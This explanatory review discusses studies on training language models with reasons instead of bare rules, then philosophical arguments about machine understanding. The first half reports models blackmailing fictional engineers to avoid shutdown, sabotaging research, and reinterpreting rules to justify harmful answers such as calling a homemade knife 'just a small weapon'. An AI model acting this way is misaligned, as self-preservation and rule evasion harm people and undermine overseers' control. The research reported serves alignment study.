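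The reasons had a clearer advantage against one kind of mistake, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this mistake was 20% with rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons can have the same effect on people. A nurse who knows that she double-checks doses because confident people make mistakes is less likely to decide that feeling confident exempts her from the rule.

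### Good actions with and without good reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used related methods on its own models. Some earlier versions of Claude would blackmail fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 22% of its opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

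They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts also turned down the temptation, but it more often discussed its values and explained its decision. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

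| What the assistant does in the training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns down a temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Turns it down and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, in more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advises a user who faces a temptation | About 3 million tokens | About 1% |

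The advice examples are the most interesting because they differ most from the tests. In the examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. In the tests, the model itself faces the temptation and can act on it with tools. If the model had learned only to turn down particular temptations, training on the examples would have had little effect on the tests, so it seems more likely that it learned something general about how to behave.

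However, the researchers also had Claude rewrite each answer, as a last step, to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have changed the tone of the advice or what it recommended, and the figure doesn't show which change mattered.

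Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This is some evidence that they were using its content, but more training might have improved both their recall and their conduct.

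The effect also survived some later reinforcement learning, in which people or software score a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers trained several versions of a smaller Claude model this way on tasks that targeted harmlessness, and the versions already trained on constitution documents kept their advantage.

Anthropic tested its own models here, and some of its staff also worked on the cheese study. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations their tests don't cover, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

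Researchers at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Training on documents about good traits improved the model's conduct in most of their tests, but they spent many weeks getting this to work. Their early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as the ethicists' diets didn't reliably match their opinions about eating meat.

### A belief that the training text hardly ever named

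In those studies, the training text stated the ideas explicitly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to instil a belief by training models only on how someone with that belief would react. They relied on the theory behind Aaron Beck's cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", influences what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try.

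The researchers chose six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they trained copies of ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They then gave the copies a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The analysis covered five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the respondent would cope or why something had happened. The copies chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%, the rate expected by chance.

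The training also affected answers to factual questions. The researchers compared copies trained on "incapable" with copies trained on "capable", using questions that both answered correctly when they had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" copies chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones. They still had the knowledge, but they behaved like someone who avoids committing to an answer because she doubts her own ability.

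Simpler explanations don't account for the whole result. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the pattern. A general shift towards positive or negative replies explained part of it, but the particular belief had about twice the effect. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text.

Two other findings fit less well with the idea that the models had acquired a belief about themselves. Their judgements of other people changed by similar amounts, even for someone called Jordan who never appeared in the training text, whereas a person who thinks she is incapable does not usually conclude that others are too. The shift in the models' replies also depended little on the situation in the question. When the researchers subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B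 fell to about 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model may therefore have become more likely to give certain kinds of reply whatever the situation, instead of applying a view of itself to each one.

### When the reason makes little difference

A model can apply a habit much more widely when its training answers include a stated reason for it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other things, such as what present to buy. It boxed only 10% of those answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

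But an irrelevant sentence that said the question came from a larger set of problems also raised the figure to 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects. The researchers could not explain this. The model may have learned to begin any answer with the sentence and to end whatever followed it with a box, which would be an association. The content of the reason made a large difference, but a comparison with no sentence at all would have exaggerated that difference.

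Another of their experiments is closer to the argument about chicken. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, clothing, pests and pets that gave weight to animals' suffering. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same practical recommendations, but with practical reasons in place of the reasons about animals. On new questions, the copy trained on reasons about suffering expressed more concern for animals. It did not mention animals when someone asked about programming.

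This comparison is useful because the two sets of examples recommended the same actions. But the score measured how much concern the model expressed, and we would expect a model trained on expressions of concern to produce more of them. A test of whether the two copies recommended different dinners would be more informative.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) varied the reasons given for a model's rules and then put the models under pressure. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. When the researchers asked the models about their choices of cheese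 or company, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Yet all three behaved much the same in tests of honesty and harmful conduct.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests without a constitution and 60% with one. After 120 steps there was almost no difference. The type of reason hardly mattered. Harmful answers increased about as slowly even in a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so the content of that rule can't explain the delay.

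The rule did affect what the models wrote. In their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b without a constitution. The models seem to have remembered the rule and found a way around it. In the study by Li and colleagues, reasons reduced this mistake.

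The results may differ partly because the researchers chose different reasons. American interests are an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, whereas the reasons about fear and shutdown were directly relevant to the tests that Li and colleagues used. Khursheed and colleagues also studied only one model, trained it once on each constitution and deliberately rewarded the harmful answers. Their results show that adding a reason to a rule isn't always enough to change conduct, but a better reason might have had more effect.

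### What a few contrary examples can do

Even without such rewards, a small number of examples can override what a model has learned from documents. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign crews to trading runs. The charter favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and never mentions cost. They then trained the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. In new cases where the charter's choice was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

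When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the assignments with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

The model's change of conduct isn't obviously unreasonable, though this result makes its commitment look shallow. The other 8,028 assignments fitted both motives, so they gave no evidence about which one to follow, and every assignment that distinguished them favoured profit. A new clerk who had read the company's charter, then saw her manager ignore it whenever following it would cost money, might conclude that the company didn't mean it, but still praise it if a visitor asked.

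The model's trouble with new cases is harder to explain away. In another experiment, the researchers demonstrated five of the charter's rules in the assignments and left the model to apply two others from what it had read. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never read the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when general descriptions replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying the two rules.

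A model can also apply an idea too broadly. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to use examples that were each reasonable to teach a model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. It began to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Later training on unrelated subjects can weaken good conduct too. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B from the study by Li and colleagues and trained them further on ordinary questions and answers. The version that had learned only from conversations lost as much as 88% of its improvement in conduct, whereas the version that had also learned from documents lost at most 39%. This was a single run, but it suggests the documents made the change more durable. However, Baines and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear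 when a model is trained in reasoning.

### Better examples, lost abilities and a change of character

Some of the improvement in these studies may have come from better training examples rather than ideas. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's conduct improved faster when they added descriptions of tools to its training conversations and made the instructions more varied. The tools were of no use in those conversations and their descriptions contained no ethical ideas, so more varied training can evidently help by itself. The animal welfare experiment suggests that reasons have an additional effect, since the researchers kept the recommendations and changed only the reasons, but it tested one small model.

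Training can also make a model look better behaved by damaging its abilities. For example, a model that can no longer send emails can't use them for blackmail. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the version of Qwen3-32B trained only on conversations scored 46% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with about 70% for the original, partly because it often failed to finish its answers. When they trained the model themselves and mixed in its own answers to ordinary questions, it scored 69%. Its rate of harmful conduct was 4%, about a tenth of the original model's, so lost ability can't explain most of the improvement in that case.

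A change of persona is a more serious rival explanation. Someone might stop buying chicken because she wants to be like a friend who doesn't eat it, without thinking about the birds. Likewise, the documents and stories may have taught a model to speak as a better character. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI systems behave in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That is hard to explain if the model had simply accepted that sabotage is wrong, because the wrongness of sabotage doesn't depend on the saboteur's name.

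Yet both explanations can be true. A thrifty character treats a low price as a reason to buy something, so a model that consistently speaks as such a character will respond to prices as the idea requires. A model that imitated thrift only superficially might praise cheap things in general but keep recommending cream cheese after its price had doubled.

### Changing the price of cream cheese

The cheese study does well on the tests of content and new cases, since different reasons for the same preference led to different opinions about subjects the transcripts never mentioned. But the test of refutation would better distinguish a reason from an association or a superficial imitation, and none of the results above comes from one. Wu and colleagues say they did not examine how their models responded to contrary evidence. The 164 contrary assignments reversed what the model did but gave it no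 reason to think the charter was mistaken.

The experiment on animal welfare came a little closer, because some prompts claimed that shrimp don't feel pain, but the scoring favoured models that remained concerned about the shrimp. That is sensible if the user has only made a doubtful claim, and developers have good reason to want values that users can't easily talk a model out of. But a model that stayed just as concerned after seeing strong evidence that shrimp feel nothing would not be acting on the idea that they suffer.

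Researchers could avoid this conflict by refuting a factual premise and leaving the value alone. For example, they could tell both cheese models that Brie now costs half as much as cream cheese. Only the model that learned to value affordable things should then switch to Brie. In a separate trial, they could say that the prices are equal, but the Brie comes from Wisconsin and the cream cheese from France. This time, only the model that learned to value American things should have a reason to switch. If neither model ever switched, it would seem that each had learned to like cream cheese without learning why. If both switched every time, they would probably be responding to a hint that the user wanted a different answer.

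## Whether such a machine understands

If a cheese model switched to Brie exactly when the price gave it a reason to, it would be acting on the idea of thrift. Someone could accept this and still doubt that the model understands thrift.

### A sentence, a subject and a feeling

A boy reads that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. If he knows what the words mean and how they fit together, he understands the sentence. To understand the seasons, he also needs to see, for example, why Christmas falls in summer in Australia and what would happen if the axis were upright. He may also feel that he understands, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether he does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood things like zips and flush toilets after trying to explain how these things work.

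A person can believe something without understanding it. A boy who trusts his teacher may believe that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, and say so in a test, with no idea how it does. A language model might likewise represent the tilt and treat it as a fact, but be unable to connect it with anything else. That is one reason to say that the model has beliefs but not understanding.

Other critics deny that the model understands even the sentence. This objection is more drastic, because a system that does not understand a sentence can hardly believe it.

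### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, so he uses an English rule book to match the shapes of the symbols he receives to the symbols he should pass back. The rules are so good that his answers could come from a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any of the conversation.

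His target was strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he contrasted this with weak AI, on which computers only simulate thought, though the simulation can be as useful as a simulation of the weather. His argument can be put like this:

1. The man in the room runs the program but does not understand Chinese.
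2. If the man does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
3. Adding cameras and motors would not help, because they would only give him more symbols to handle.
4. A different program would not help either, even one that copied a Chinese speaker's brain.
5. Therefore, running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Defenders of the systems reply reject premise 2. They hold that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

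But suppose someone asks this man in Chinese whether he likes noodles, and the rules lead him to write that he loves them. Asked in English, he says he can't stand them. We could naturally say that there are two sets of opinions in one head, and we couldn't infer from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese what the other one understands. Searle's answer therefore doesn't establish premise 2. The systems reply also doesn't show that the system understands, only that Searle may have looked for understanding in the wrong place.

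The robot reply is an objection to premise 3. If the computer controlled a robot that could see and pick up noodles, its symbols would be connected to noodles. Searle answered by putting the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from a television camera and others move the robot's arms, but the man still knows only the rules. Searle added that anyone who gives this reply has conceded that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols. He was right, but many people would happily concede it, since a robot that understood Chinese would still be a machine. The rest of his answer depends on premise 2, because he again looks for understanding only in the man.

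The brain simulator reply rejects premise 4 using the example of a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes arranged like those neurons. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

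However, some simulations produce the real thing. If a computer simulates a clerk adding up a bill, the customer gets a real total. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. A supporter of Searle can say that the computer's addition is only apparent too, because people interpret its symbols as numbers, but this is hard to maintain about a till that always gives the right change. Searle held that a mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he didn't identify those powers, so we can't check whether a given machine has them.

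Searle discussed programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories, but said his argument didn't depend on their details. A person could run a language model by multiplying weights and activations on paper, without needing to understand the text. Yet someone can accept Searle's conclusion that running a program isn't enough for understanding and still think that language models understand. If training gives a model's states the function of tracking the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, then the model's understanding could depend on its training history as well as its program.

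The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion from a broader one. The narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer seem to understand when it doesn't, and the broader one is that human minds aren't computational systems. The argument for the narrow conclusion is simpler.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by simply looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Even if users had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth.

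Block thought this machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. But it would talk about chickens as sensibly as a person does, so no test of its conversation could distinguish it from a person. If we agree that it understands nothing, then we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system understands.

The machine differs from a person in how it works inside. Its entries about chickens are no more connected to each other than to an entry about trams. If the programmers learned that chickens feel no pain, they would have to rewrite every affected conversation, whereas a person who learned this could work out many of the consequences herself.

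Nobody could build such a machine, and one objection to Block's example is that we therefore shouldn't trust our intuitions about it. But because nobody could build one, a long and varied conversation is good evidence that a real system isn't using a table. The conversation is then valuable as evidence of how the system works inside, which supports Block's point. His example also leaves open whether a better organised program would understand, though Searle denied that it would.

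### Consciousness, a living body and commitment

Some philosophers think that good organisation alone is not enough for understanding. Searle thought consciousness was also essential, and held that even an unconscious belief counts as a mental state only because it could become conscious. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that thoughts are about things because of what it is like to have them. Galen Strawson described two men listening to the news in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. They hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them.

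The best reply is that we judge whether the Frenchman understood by what he can do afterwards. If he had the experience but couldn't tell his wife that the trains were on strike, we would say he only thought he had understood. So the experience isn't enough for understanding, but it could still be necessary. Goldstein and Levinstein set theories of this kind aside because it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have the relevant properties. As long as we can't tell, someone who thinks understanding requires experience should be unsure whether language models understand, not certain that they don't.

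Enactivists, such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, think that understanding begins with a body that has to keep itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is food only because the bacterium needs to eat. A language model has nothing at stake in this sense. If it wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible, the user may die, but the model will be unaffected. Giving the model a camera wouldn't answer this objection, because a camera wouldn't give it needs.

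A creature's needs explain why things matter to it, but they don't obviously explain how a mathematician understands that there is no largest prime number, which makes no difference to her survival. An enactivist can reply that her mathematics grew out of a living creature's dealings with the world. People may come to understand things that way, but this doesn't show that there is no other way. The enactivist objection is much stronger for hunger, fear and pain. A model could know a great deal about how chickens suffer and still not know what pain feels like, as any injured animal does.

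Robert Brandom thinks that understanding consists in taking part in a social practice. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but a person who says it also commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured, gives up the right to call it green and owes a reason if someone challenges her. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz note that philosophers have found this tradition well suited to language models, which have learned many such connections between concepts. It is less clear that a model commits itself to anything. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund.

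Beckmann and Queloz mention one reply, that it is enough that other people can assess whether a system applies its concepts correctly. That seems too weak a requirement, because we also assess thermometers. A better reply is that a chatbot can give reasons, withdraw a claim when someone refutes it and stop relying on what followed from it. It often does this badly, and it usually can't be held to the claim the next day. But a system with a lasting memory could be, so on Brandom's account the obstacle seems to be current designs rather than machines as such.

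### Grasping connections

Many philosophers treat understanding a subject as an ability that comes in degrees. A mechanic understands a car better than its owner does, but the owner still understands some of it. Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections", and later writers have added the abilities to explain why something is so and to say what would happen if things were different. Researchers can test a machine for these abilities without first deciding whether it is conscious, though anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will say that the tests don't settle whether the machine understands.

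Beckmann and Queloz look for such connections inside networks and distinguish three levels of them. A model at the lowest level connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was the topic. When they held the activation along this direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. A model at the second level connects things into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. A model at the highest level finds a principle that unites many facts.

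Their best example of a principle comes from a small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, as we add hours on a clock. Here 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of those right too.

Researchers then worked out its method. It treats each number as an angle, adds the angles and scores every possible answer c. In simplified form, the score is

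score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes five different values. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes every cosine equal to 1, so it gets the highest possible score. A single small value of k would not be precise enough. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, but with k = 40 it scores −0.61, so a sum over several values picks out the right answer clearly.

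This network shows why Block was right to care about inner organisation. It answered all its training sums correctly both when it relied on memory and when it had found the method, so anyone who tested it only on those sums would have missed the change. On the graded view, it came to understand addition only a little, because it can't explain its method or use it to share out sweets.

Large language models combine methods of very different quality. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model estimates that the answer is around 92, works out separately that it ends in 5, and combines the two. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from plain memorisation to general principles. In an experiment they describe, Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but largely kept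 its ability to reason and to answer questions about a given passage.

When a model uses such a mixture of mechanisms, we can't tell from a correct answer which one produced it. Even if the model has found the right principle, a cruder mechanism can still have more influence on its answer.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

If a model's mechanisms are so uneven, it might explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as haiku, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

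- When models judged whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doubles this figure so that guessing would score 100%.
- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.
- When they had to change something so that it became an example, or stopped being one, they also failed 40% of the time.

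GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

Some of the failures may be less serious than they look. Models receive words as tokens, which makes it hard to detect rhymes and syllables, or the letters in "strawberry". Tokenization wouldn't explain mistakes about game theory, however.

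In another test, models produced examples and later judged them without being told where they came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%. Reasoning helped less when models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

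*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 gave perfect instructions for comparing decimals but, when asked directly, said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that the design of language models makes such failures unavoidable, because nothing in next-token training connects a model's instructions with its calculations. But the analysis leaves out models that use tools or write out their working, as many chatbots now do for such questions. It is also unclear why the design would rule out a method that the small network learned for addition on a circle.

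### Newer results

Beckmann and Queloz thought that models were much better at applying principles learned in training than at discovering new ones during use. *EurekaBench* (2026) offers some newer evidence from notes that recent models kept while investigating scientific questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was studying the brain's response to speech. It found a weaker response when a passage was repeated, and at first attributed this to the repetition. It then tested one paragraph three times in a row, and the response to the second reading was about three times as strong as to the first. The model dropped its explanation, suggested that the timing of each reading was the cause, and noted that later comparisons should use a control at the same point in the recording.

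Revising an explanation after a surprising result, and drawing a general lesson from it, is a good sign of understanding on the graded view. But the paper presents these notes as successes, so they don't show how often models do this well. A model that writes down the need for a control could still fail to use one, just as GPT-4o failed to rhyme.

Critics sometimes mistake correct reasoning from a hypothesis for a failure of understanding. *Position* (2026), which argues that models lack an important kind of human memory, describes a model that first answered that the sun rises in the east, then answered "West" after reading a hypothesis that the Earth's rotation had reversed. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has no stable grasp of the facts. But if the Earth turned the other way, the sun would rise in the west, and we would be impressed by a child who worked that out. The answer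 would be a failure only if the model had lost track of which way the Earth really turns.

### Whether people would pass

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their exercises to people. They say no human would give the combination of answers that GPT-4o gave about rhyme, but their definitions partly guarantee this. They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. So if someone defined a haiku perfectly but couldn't recognise one, this would show that the definition wasn't a keystone rather than that the person had potemkin understanding. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, but its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

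People fail some tests of this kind. For the 1987 film *A Private Universe*, interviewers asked 23 students, graduates and staff at Harvard to explain either the seasons or the phases of the moon, and 21 of them revealed misconceptions. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. Most succeeded when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but hardly anyone did when a rule of the same form was about letters and numbers. We conclude that these people's understanding was patchy, not that they understood nothing.

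People and models also give similar answers in some everyday reasoning cases. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found the answers so similar that it checked whether some of its human participants were bots, and found no sign that they were. Similar answers don't prove that the same thing is happening inside. But anyone who says pattern matching rules out understanding in a model would need to be sure that people aren't often doing the same.

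A higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and models judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The model Kimi K3 scored higher than people generally did, although one person scored higher still. But some of the people's apparent mistakes came from an inconsistency in the instructions, which their reasoning helped to expose. The models followed the instructions as written.

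Mancoridis and colleagues make a more useful point about the pattern of mistakes. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables understands that a haiku has a fixed form, but will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the problem with a few questions. If a model gives the right definition and then makes unpredictable mistakes, a few questions won't reveal what it has misunderstood. To find out how far people and models differ, researchers would have to give both the same exercises and see whose mistakes are more consistent.
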